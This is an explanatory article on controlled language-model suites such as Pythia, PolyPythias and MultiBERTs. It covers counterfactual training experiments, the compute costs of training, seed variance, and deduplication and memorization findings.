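# Controlled language model suites and the cost of counterfactual training experiments

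## What a controlled model suite is and why it is built

A controlled model suite is a family of language models that researchers train to differ only in chosen, documented ways, such as size, random seed or training text. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. During training it picks up grammar, facts and stereotypes, but the finished model contains no record of where each came from. A suite lets researchers look for causes by comparing models. If two models share everything except one feature of their training data and behave differently, either that feature or chance produced the difference.

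Such work tries to answer counterfactual questions about training. Suppose a model tends to link nurses with women. To learn whether the pronouns in its training text caused this, one would train the model again on the same text with the pronouns altered. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) asked how their own models' properties would change if the corpus had different properties. A counterfactual training experiment trains a model again with one thing changed, to see how the change affects the finished model. The run without the change is the control arm, and the run with it is the treated arm.

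Comparing two existing models avoids the expense of training new ones, but it rarely shows what caused the difference in their performance. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) point out in *open-sci-ref-0.02* that published models differ in size, length of training, architecture, data and training settings all at once. For example, EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, averages 0.52 on their eleven tests. A model of the same size that they trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, averages 0.57 with a thirteenth of the computation. The multilingual data could account for the gap, but so could EuroLLM's different architecture, way of splitting text or training recipe.

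Statistical analysis of existing models can partly substitute for controlled experiments. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a database of public models, from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, to study how design decisions affect performance. This approach costs little and covers model sizes at which few people can afford experiments. But like other observational work, it is prone to confounding. Developers who adopt a newer architecture often also adopt newer data and longer training, and no regression can fully separate choices that nearly always occur together.

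Commercial chat systems are even less suitable for research. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that companies update these systems, sometimes without notice, and add hidden instructions and filters, so outsiders cannot tell which component produced an answer. Downloadable weights solve both problems, but answering questions about training data often also requires the data itself and copies of the model saved at different points in training. Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia, OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and SmolLM (from Hugging Face) among the most open models.

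### What happens in a training run

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Text reaches the model as tokens, usually words or parts of words; a program called a tokenizer does the splitting, and may turn "dogs" into one token or into "dog" and "s". At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how badly it predicted the token that actually came next. For $D$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_D$ it is

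$$L = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \ln p(t_i \mid \text{the tokens before } t_i \text{ in its context}).$$

A token that the model gave a probability of one quarter adds 1.39 to the sum, and a token it predicted with certainty adds nothing.

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. In the Pythia suite, each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps, or almost exactly 300 billion tokens. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate and batch size.

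The most common optimizers, Adam and its variants, base each update on earlier batches as well as the latest one. For every parameter they keep a running average of recent gradients (the slopes of the loss) and another of their squares, together called the optimizer state. *Transformer Math*, a guide from EleutherAI, the group that built Pythia, gives 12 bytes per parameter for the optimizer's data, including a high-precision copy of the weights. The weights themselves take 2 bytes per parameter in the 16-bit format that models commonly compute with. A model with 12 billion parameters therefore needs 144 gigabytes for the optimizer's data and 24 gigabytes for the weights.

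A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can use the weights alone to study the model as it was at that point. To continue the run exactly as it would have gone, they also need the optimizer state and the run's position in the training data and the learning-rate schedule.

A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, the most important of which are the starting weights and the order of the training text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) report that Pythia's training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. They also warn that the same code, data and hyperparameters can yield quite different final performance under another seed, and that conclusions from single runs may therefore mislead. Before attributing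 a difference between two models to the treatment, researchers have to ask whether a new seed alone would have made as large a difference.

### Holding everything else the same

Some model suites are very tightly controlled. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), researchers trained three architectures in parallel, with six seeds each, so that all three saw the same sequences at the same steps. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models from identical initial weights on Pythia's data in Pythia's order. Three of the runs differed only in the learning rate of the readout, the network's last matrix, which turns its internal state into a score for each token. Raising that rate made the readout develop earlier and hardly changed the final loss. The rate is the natural explanation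 for the earlier development, but He and colleagues trained each model only once, so the effect can't be compared with the variation between seeds.

In other cases "everything else the same" has no single meaning. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of tokenizer affects a model. Comparing the existing Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models would not isolate this effect, because the two families also differ in data, architecture and length of training. So they trained fourteen models with different tokenizers but the same architecture and data sources, and gave tokens shared by several vocabularies the same starting values. But tokenizers pack text at different densities, so the models could be trained on equal numbers of tokens or equal amounts of text, but not both. A budget of 100 billion tokens covers about 100 gigabytes of text with the ByT5 tokenizer, which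 works byte by byte, and 471 gigabytes with Gemma-2's. They equalized the tokens, because equal text would have meant unequal numbers of training steps, and trained four further models on equal text as a check.

Hyperparameters raise a similar difficulty, because a learning rate that suits one architecture may work badly for another. A comparison at one shared rate then measures how well that rate suits each architecture as much as it measures the architectures themselves. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares architectures using models that, at a given size, share their training tokens, data order, seed and tokenizer, but it runs each configuration at its own two or three best learning rates. This varies the learning rate along with the architecture, but it is a fairer test of what each architecture can do when used properly.

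Tight control also limits how widely a result applies. Nezhurina and colleagues trained models on nine corpora with one recipe, so their results estimate the effect of changing the corpus with that tokenizer, architecture and optimizer. They caution that the results may differ if any of these change.

### Three forms of the experiment

In a run from scratch, researchers make the change before the first training step and then train the whole model. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) defines controlled pretraining experiments this way, as training models from the beginning to isolate the effect of a targeted change to the data, the architecture or the learning objective. The readout experiment and the fourteen tokenizer models both use this design. It answers the counterfactual question most directly, but it requires a complete training run for every treated arm.

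A resumed run starts from a checkpoint, with something changed from that point on. For their pronoun experiment, Biderman and colleagues restored the weights and optimizer state that Pythia models had 21 billion tokens before the end of training, with about 7% of the run left. They then trained on the same remaining data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The original model serves as a twin run, a control that is identical to the treated run up to the moment of the change. Resuming from a checkpoint saves most of the computation, but the result shows the effect of a late change. The treated model had already trained on 93% of its text with the pronouns unaltered, and a model that had never trained on the original pronouns might have turned out differently.

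The cheapest controlled experiments make a small change to a training run already being done for other purposes, or combine many small changes in one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B, a fully documented model of about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and conducted ten experiments during the run. For example, they inserted facts about invented entities and answers to test questions. The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the tokens, and the original OLMo-2-1B served as the control for all of them. This design assumes that the experiments do not affect one another. It also suits only changes to a small fraction of the data, so it could not be used to study what a model would be like without any web text.

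### Six operations per parameter per token

The cost of all this follows from a simple rule. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, is roughly

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting. When a model processes a token, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2P$ operations. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, costs about twice as much, because the program needs gradients both for the weights of each layer and for the signals passing through it. That adds $4P$.

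For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives

$$6 \times (12 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{22}$$

operations.

The figure is an estimate. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token of the vocabulary, and this lowers the figure for the same model to $2.0 \times 10^{22}$. They also leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones in its context. By their formulas, this adds a fraction of about $n_{\text{ctx}}/(12\,d_{\text{model}})$, where $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the context length in tokens and $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the network, or 3% for Pythia-12B. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) exceeds $6PD$ by 12 to 20% for the Llama 2 models. Errors of this size seldom matter for large models. The European Commission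 (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models and accepts estimates of training compute within 30%.

The rule is much less accurate for very small models. For Pythia-70M, the omitted context term comes to about a third. Only 19 million of that model's 70 million parameters lie outside the embeddings, so the estimate changes almost fourfold depending on whether embeddings are counted. Anyone comparing compute among the smallest models needs to state which parameters they include.

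By this rule, a treated arm trained from scratch at the size of Pythia-12B takes another $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A resumed run over the last 21 billion tokens would take about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$. Each of the 31-million-parameter readout runs, on 10 billion tokens, took about $1.9 \times 10^{18}$, less than a ten-thousandth of one full run at 12 billion parameters. Shrinking the model and its training text saves far more compute than any other method, which is why so many controlled experiments use small models.

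Results from small models can mislead, however. Nezhurina and colleagues compared nine corpora. One of them, MixtureVitae, ranked near the bottom with models of 0.13 billion parameters but came close to FineWeb-Edu, a strong competitor, at 1.7 billion, so a researcher who had tested only the smallest size would have rejected it.

### Five ways to spend limited compute

Researchers work within these costs in five main ways. Pythia trains models of many sizes with the same recipe and data order. PolyPythias and earlier repeated-seed suites train the same model with different random seeds to measure how much of a result is due to chance. DataDecide trains models of up to a billion parameters on 25 different corpora. Work in the tradition of BabyLM, a challenge to train models on about as much language as a child encounters, uses so little training text that a laboratory can afford to filter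 it and retrain many times. Other researchers run their experiments inside larger training runs, chiefly those of the OLMo models.

These approaches differ partly because researchers disagree about which way of saving compute does the least harm: using fewer seeds, fewer corpora or smaller models, or retraining only part of a run. Underlying this disagreement are two disputed factual questions, whether partial retraining gives the same answer as a run from scratch and whether findings from small models hold for large ones.

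## Pythia: one recipe trained at many sizes

EleutherAI built Pythia to study how language models change during training and how those changes depend on size. No public family of models suited either question. Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance in their design, for example in how they arranged the layers. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately. Pythia's models run the two parts in parallel instead of one after the other, which speeds up training. Earlier work had reported that this harmed models below about 6 billion parameters, but Biderman and colleagues did it at every size so that small and large models would share a design. The expected harm did not appear, and Pythia scored about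 as well as OPT, a family of models from Meta, at matching sizes.

### What earlier families lacked

Biderman and colleagues set three requirements for a scientific suite. Outsiders must be able to obtain the models and the training data. All the models must train on the same text in the same order, with intermediate checkpoints and a record of exactly which text came before each checkpoint. The models must also share one reasonable design and span several orders of magnitude in size.

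Each well-known model family of the time lacked something needed for controlled experiments. OpenAI released only one checkpoint per size for GPT-2 and offered GPT-3 only through a paid service. Meta did not publish OPT's training data. People treated GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's own earlier series, as a suite, but its models differed in architecture, training code, tokenizer and data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues still used it in 2022 to study how memorization grows with model size, because they could find nothing better.

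BLOOM, a multilingual family of up to 176 billion parameters, came closer, with a mostly consistent data order and at least eight checkpoints per model. But when a BLOOM run became unstable, its developers rewound it and skipped the text that had caused the problem. They did not document these changes, so BLOOM models of different sizes also differ slightly in their training data, in unknown ways.

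### Eight sizes and one data order

The Pythia models are trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, books, web pages and computer code. Biderman and colleagues considered a multilingual corpus but doubted the quality of those available and had no comparable set of tests for other languages. The Pile contains 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer. Each run uses 300 billion, so the standard models make slightly less than one pass through it.

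| Model | Parameters outside embeddings | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 0.0010 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 | 1,800 |
| 410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 740 |
| 1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 0.0002 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 110 |
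| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 44 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 25 |

Parts of the recipe change with model size. The learning rate falls as the models grow, largely following the settings OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Depth does not always increase with size, and the 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the smallest had 170 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. A comparison between two Pythia sizes therefore holds the text and its order fixed, while width, depth and learning rate all change together.

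Every Pythia model was trained with a batch size of 2,097,152 tokens, which is four to eight times the customary size for models under a billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues had no trouble getting the small models to converge, although the conventional advice was to use smaller batches to avoid convergence failures. Because the batch size is the same, all the models have had the same number of updates on the same text at any given step.

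Each model has 154 checkpoints: the starting weights, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every thousand steps. The project's README, as reproduced in the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, describes a tool that rebuilds the training batches and writes out the token sequences for a chosen range of steps. If an ability appears in a model between steps 4,000 and 5,000, a researcher can inspect all 1,024,000 sequences from that interval, and then check whether the other sizes, which trained on the same sequences, gained it too.

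Biderman and colleagues used this record to compare how often a term had appeared in training before a checkpoint with the model's accuracy on questions involving that term. Their pronoun experiment also relied on the record. Optimizer state files are so large that EleutherAI posts only those for the final step, so outsiders who want to resume a run exactly from an earlier step must first request them.

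### Why EleutherAI trained everything twice

The current Pythia models are a second version. In the first, now called v0, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models were trained with batches of 4 million tokens and the others with batches of 2 million, because Biderman and colleagues did not yet know that one batch size would work for all. The learning rate also fell by different amounts during training, to a tenth of its peak in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and to zero in the two largest.

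The effects of either inconsistency could be mistaken for effects of model size. A model with double batches makes half as many updates from the same text. If the 6.9B model had pulled unexpectedly far ahead of the 2.8B at the end of training, the schedule could have explained the gap as well as the extra parameters. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite with both settings made uniform, which doubled the cost, and replaced the public files in March 2023. They also added checkpoints from the first 512 steps. When they repeated all their analyses on the new models, the findings held. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, the documentation for a small model added later, also reports that retraining did not affect benchmark performance. It took this second suite to learn that the inconsistencies had apparently done little harm.

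All the models trained in the 16-bit number format fp16 except the 1B model, according to the README. That model's loss spiked late in training and did not recover, so EleutherAI trained it in bf16 instead, a format that covers a wider range of values with less precision. An oddity that appears only at 1 billion parameters could therefore come from the model's size, its number format or its unusual shape. The README also records that a typing error made one early model smaller than intended, and that EleutherAI replaced it in January 2023.

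### The deduplicated copy as an experiment

Large text collections contain many near-copies of the same document. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that removing them produced better models that memorized less. Biderman and colleagues therefore trained all eight sizes again on a deduplicated Pile. At each size, the standard model serves as the control and the model trained on deduplicated data as the treatment.

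They found the near-copies with MinHash, a method for estimating how much two documents overlap. It treats each document as a set of short fragments and defines the similarity of sets $A$ and $B$ as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

A hash function assigns every fragment an effectively random number. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals $J$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short list of numbers, and comparing two lists gives an estimate of $J$. A program can then find near-copies in a huge corpus without comparing full texts. Pythia's threshold was 0.87, so two documents of 100 fragments each would have to share at least 94 to exceed it.

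Deduplication left 207 billion tokens, so the treated models trained on this smaller corpus about one and a half times to keep the length of training at 300 billion tokens. This equalized compute but complicated the experiment. Deduplication had removed accidental repetition, but roughly the last third of training deliberately repeated text from the first pass.

The two arms differ in other ways too. The Pile repeats some sources to give them extra weight. Deleting near-copies undoes this, so the treated models trained on a different mixture of sources. The text also came in a different order. Each arm has only one run at each size, so chance variation is unmeasured.

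Comparing the models at an earlier checkpoint removes one of these complications. At step 93,000, the deduplicated models had not yet begun their second pass through the data, and both sets of models were at the same point in the learning-rate schedule. In the scores Biderman and colleagues published for that step, the deduplicated models led on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, at seven of the eight sizes, by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and tied at 2.8B. By the end of training they led at all eight sizes, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The lead had narrowed at six sizes, as one might expect if models learn less from repeated text than from new text, but the changes are small. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the standard models finished ahead at the six smaller sizes and behind at the two largest.

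Biderman and colleagues concluded that deduplication did not clearly improve performance, which agreed with EleutherAI's earlier work on a 20-billion-parameter model and disagreed with other papers. They suggested that the sources the Pile repeats may be good enough for the repetition to do no harm, or that others had found a benefit because their data was of low quality. The scores fit this conclusion, except possibly on LAMBADA, where the deduplicated models led at all eight sizes. That lead is weaker evidence than eight independent trials would be, because the deduplicated models all saw the data in the same order, and a lucky order could have helped all of them.

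The control arm also shows that most of the deduplicated 160M model's late decline on LAMBADA must have a cause other than its second pass through the data. Between step 93,000 and the end of training, that model's score fell from 39.8% to 34.2%. The standard 160M model, which made no second pass, fell from 36.8% to 32.8% over the same period.

One of the eight pairs may not compare the two corpora, because EleutherAI appears to have trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the standard Pile by mistake. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the evidence in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They developed a statistical test of whether a model derives from a particular training run, based on traces that the order of the training text leaves in the model. A match as strong as the one they found would have a probability of $10^{-60}$ if the model were independent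 of the standard Pile's training order.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a later investigation made with EleutherAI's help, approached the question by retraining the model from its published initial weights on each version of the Pile in turn. It reports that the standard text brought the weights closer to the published checkpoints in every setup that tried both. In the closest setup, the distance was 2.36 for the standard text and 2.63 for the deduplicated text. For the 70M model, which was not in doubt, the deduplicated text gave the closer match, as expected. The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", since none of the runs reproduced the published weights exactly. The runs used fewer graphics processors than EleutherAI had, so the program added up the gradients in a different grouping, and the resulting rounding differences grew from step to step.

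The same investigation found faulty uploads of the standard 2.8B model. In one file format, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint from the same step. A researcher who downloaded those files to measure the effect of deduplication would have compared a model with itself and found no effect. EleutherAI has begun to repair the files. Until it settles which data the deduplicated model trained on, analyses of deduplication should exclude the 2.8B pair, and only seven of the eight sizes in the published averages provide a usable comparison.

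### Does training order affect memorization?

Because Pythia's data order is public, Biderman and colleagues could test whether models memorize text seen late in training more readily than text seen early. They expected that they would, reasoning that a model has less time to absorb later text into its general representations. If they were right, developers could protect sensitive text by choosing when in training the model sees it.

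They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model's continuation matched the next 32 tokens exactly. They chose the number 32 more or less arbitrarily. Trying all reasonable combinations of lengths would have taken about as much compute as retraining the suite.

If order makes no difference, memorized sequences should be scattered through training at a constant average rate. The number $N$ in a batch should then follow a Poisson distribution,

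$$P(N = n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!},$$

with the same average $\lambda$ from beginning to end. For the 12B models, standard and deduplicated, Biderman and colleagues counted memorized sequences in batches of 512 and plotted the quantiles of the counts against those of the best-fitting Poisson distribution. The fit was extremely good, and they concluded that training order has little influence on memorization. Developers therefore could not keep text from being memorized by placing it first or last. They still recommended placing sensitive text at the start, so that developers could notice unwanted memorization before the run was over.

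Such a plot can rule out a large effect of order, but a small one would be easy to miss. Suppose batches contain 8 memorized sequences on average, and the true rate climbs steadily from 7.6 at the start of training to 8.4 at the end. Text at the end would then be about 10% more likely to be memorized than text at the start. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so a constant rate would give a variance of 8. The climbing rate would give 8.05, a difference too small to see on the plot.

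More sensitive methods have since found an effect of order. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, defined memorization as the effect of training on a sequence on the model's ability to predict that same sequence. Observing this directly would require a second model that never trained on the sequence. They estimated it instead with difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. Write $\bar{Y}_c(g)$ for the average log-probability that the model at checkpoint $c$ gives to sequences it trained on at step $g$, and $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ for the average on held-out sequences. The estimate is

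$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left[\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right] - \left[\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right].$$

The first bracket is the model's improvement on the trained sequences since just before it trained on them. The second subtracts its improvement over the same period on text it never trained on. This assumes that the model would have improved by the same amount on both groups if it had trained on neither.

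Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the deduplicated Pythia models, using 100 sequences from every thousand steps and 2,000 held-out sequences. By the end of the first pass, the effect was strongest for the most recent text and no longer statistically significant for much of the earlier text. They attribute this to the learning rate, because large early updates overwrite what came before, while small late updates leave more of it in place. They acknowledge that their results conflict with those of Biderman and colleagues and suspect that the different measures and statistics explain why.

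That explanation is plausible. Their measure registers any rise in a sequence's probability, whereas the Pythia study counted only exact reproduction of 32 tokens. Models are far from reproducing most sequences exactly, so recent training could make many of them slightly more probable and hardly change the count. Many of the sequences that a model does reproduce exactly are probably stock passages, such as software licences, that recur throughout the corpus, so the position of any one copy matters little.

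Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how strongly a sequence's position in training correlates with the probability the model assigns it. In Pythia and OLMo models, the correlation was between 0.001 and 0.1, which is tiny but unmistakable with up to a million sequences. Pythia's two versions of the 6.9B model, standard and deduplicated, provided a control. The standard model trained on much of the same text in an unrelated order, and its probabilities showed almost no correlation with the deduplicated model's training order. The trend in the deduplicated model must therefore come from its own training order, not from some peculiarity of the later text.

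So training order has a small effect on how well a model predicts its training text, and any effect on exact reproduction in the 12B models was too small for the original plot to show. The practical advice has hardly changed, since Lesci and colleagues also recommend putting sensitive text early, though their reason is that the model will retain less of it.

### What researchers still use it for

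The Pythia models are outdated as language models. EleutherAI never trained them to follow instructions, and a 12-billion-parameter model from 2023 is a poor guide to what current systems can do. Researchers still use them because the record of their training is complete. Kuditipudi and colleagues needed this record to show that a developer could recognize a copy of its own model. They tested 29 models that other people had made by further training Pythia models, and in 25 of them they could still detect the original data order with high confidence ($p \le 10^{-8}$).

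Other researchers reuse the recipe to train new models, as He and colleagues did for their readout experiments. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) released *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, a new run of the 160M model with more closely spaced early checkpoints, for a study of why models temporarily score below chance during training. EleutherAI has added models with 31 and 14 million parameters at the request of researchers who study the internal workings of models and wanted smaller ones with the same training setup. It has also trained the five smallest standard models in the extended suite, up to 410M, with nine more random seeds each, so researchers can measure chance variation, which the original suite didn't allow.

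## Repeating the same run with different random seeds

Suppose a model trained on altered text scores two points lower on a test than a model trained on the original text. To interpret the gap, we need to know how much two models' scores differ when only the seed changes. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two runs of the same recipe has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is one point, two such runs would differ by two points or more about one time in six.

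Researchers often skip this check. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been ranking fine-tuning recipes (ways of training a finished model further) on the assumption that repeating a recipe would give the same score. When the team repeated a recipe with new seeds, the variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions.

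### The first repeated-seed suites

BERT, a model Google released in 2018, fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Thousands of papers have reported findings about it, mostly from a few published checkpoints. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) objected that such findings describe one trained model and may not hold for the training procedure that produced it. For *The MultiBERTs*, they trained BERT-Base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, and released all 25 final models. They also released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs.

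They used the suite to study gender bias in a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to. Their bias score is the correlation between how the system treats 60 occupations and the share of workers in each occupation who are women. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. In a closer comparison of two seeds, one averaged 0.37 and the other 0.57.

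Sellam and colleagues then trained each model for 50,000 more steps on text with gendered pronouns swapped at random, which lowered the score by 0.16 on average, less than the gap between those two seeds. A researcher who compared an untreated model from the first seed with a treated model from the second could easily have concluded that the treatment increased bias.

They could detect the effect because each treated model continued from its own control, so the two shared most of the peculiarities of their seed. For a treated score $T$ and a control score $C$,

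$$\operatorname{Var}(T - C) = \operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(C) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(T, C),$$

and sharing a seed makes the last term large. To test the average difference, they drew 25 seeds at random from the 25, allowing repeats, drew test examples in the same way, and recalculated the difference. After 1,000 such draws, the share in which the effect had the wrong sign served as the p-value, which was 0.001. Both kinds of resampling matter. In another comparison, resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling the occupations as well raised it to 0.13.

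Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) did similar work with GPT-2, which, like current chat models, predicts the next token. Its Mistral project, unrelated to the later French company, trained five models with 124 million parameters and five with 355 million, and saved 610 checkpoints from each run. Many early runs crashed, at different points, because numbers in the attention calculation grew too large for the 16-bit format. The crashes were worse in the larger models. The team fixed them by doing that calculation in 32 bits and scaling down its inputs in deeper layers. It still suspected that some completed runs had "structural flaws", because a safeguard against numerical errors had settled at unusually low values.

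### Ten runs at 7 billion parameters

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained the largest models in this line of work for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with the architecture of Meta's Llama-2-7B on 210 billion tokens each. The data and its order were identical, and only the starting weights differed. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings with about 10,000 questions. It was 0.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,165 science questions, and 2.2 on COPA, which has only 100 questions about cause and effect. A one-point gain from a new corpus would therefore stand out from seed variation on HellaSwag but not on COPA.

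When both are measured as one standard deviation, seed variation is larger than the error from the limited number of questions on five of the fourteen tests that Madaan and colleagues used, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Neither source of error is negligible. Madaan and colleagues note that seed variation is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model's score, but they are comparing one standard deviation with an interval that extends almost two standard errors on either side.

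They also recommend scoring models by the probability they give the right answer instead of counting correct choices, because this gives a much higher ratio of average score to seed variation. The ratio exaggerates the benefit, since a model that guesses at random also gets a high average. If one subtracts the chance level first, the probability score still does better on ARC-Challenge and COPA but does worse on HellaSwag.

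### PolyPythias

Van der Wal and colleagues retrained the five smallest Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with different random seeds. Their 45 new runs on the standard Pile bring each size to ten seeds and add about 7,000 checkpoints.

| Suite | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints per run | What differs between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base, one size | 25 | 1, with 28 more for five runs | Starting weights and data order |
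| Mistral | 124 and 355 million | 5 per size | 610 | Random seed |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | 21, unreleased | Starting weights |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million, five sizes | 10 per size | 154 | Starting weights and data order |

Each new seed also repacks the documents, so a sequence from one run usually has no exact counterpart in another. Researchers who want to compare two runs on the same training text therefore have to match documents or shorter passages. A new shuffle may also change which documents in the Pile a run never reaches.

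The main PolyPythias runs vary the starting weights and the data order together, so they cannot show which matters more. The release also includes six models with 160 million parameters, three that vary only the data order and three that vary only the starting weights. These are enough to explore the two effects separately but too few to estimate either precisely.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated the same two sources of variation in a 300-million-parameter model, using five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Estimates from five runs are rough, but these fit the earlier finding that any small disturbance can produce most of the variation in final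 loss. If this also holds at 7 billion parameters, Madaan and colleagues captured most of the variation even though they fixed the data order.

### Similar scores, different answers

In PolyPythias, models of the same size nearly always reached similar average accuracy. They agreed much less about individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

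where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Late in training, κ between the original run and the new seeds was about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that the two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

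If a treated model and its control were trained with different seeds, it is not unusual for them to answer a third of the questions differently. Claims about particular answers, such as that removing some text made the model lose a certain fact, therefore need repeated runs even when average scores are stable. However, the one-third figure comes from small models that often guess. More accurate models have less room to disagree, since two that each answer 95% of the questions correctly must agree on at least 90%.

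Averages can also hide large differences between seeds on unusual inputs. After the MultiBERTs were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, models with different seeds agreed on about 90% of ordinary examples. But on examples designed to mislead models that rely on words the two sentences share, accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points between seeds.

Agreement between the PolyPythias models does not rise steadily. It peaks at a κ of about 0.7 near step 1,000 and falls to about 0.5 by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all start with the same wrong answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern by comparing the models' full predictions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

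$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s} p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is zero when two models give every possible next token $s$ the same probability and grows as their predictions separate. Between steps 16 and 256, the models become more alike as they learn how common each token is. They then separate until about step 2,000, as each begins to use context in its own way, although all of them are improving.

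After that they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster. The smallest models end about as far apart as they began. The models' predictions agree most on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", while on rare words they end further apart than they started. An experiment that filters out a rare construction therefore measures behavior where seeds differ most. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of the two failed runs described below in their results for 410 million parameters, so they probably understate how much normal runs of that size agree.

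The order in which abilities develop is much more stable. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read properties such as parts of speech from the models' internal states. At every size, this information starts to appear around step 1,000 and nears its final level by about step 10,000. The curves for different sizes have correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. Any curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly, and all the runs share a batch size and a learning-rate warm-up, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look that models in general learn on the same schedule. They do show that changing the seed rarely shifts the timing of these phases much.

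### Two failed runs at 410 million parameters

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' final accuracy on tasks where every model did better than guessing, and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the 50 runs were flagged, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) also found that these two runs' final predictions were unusually far from those of the other seeds.

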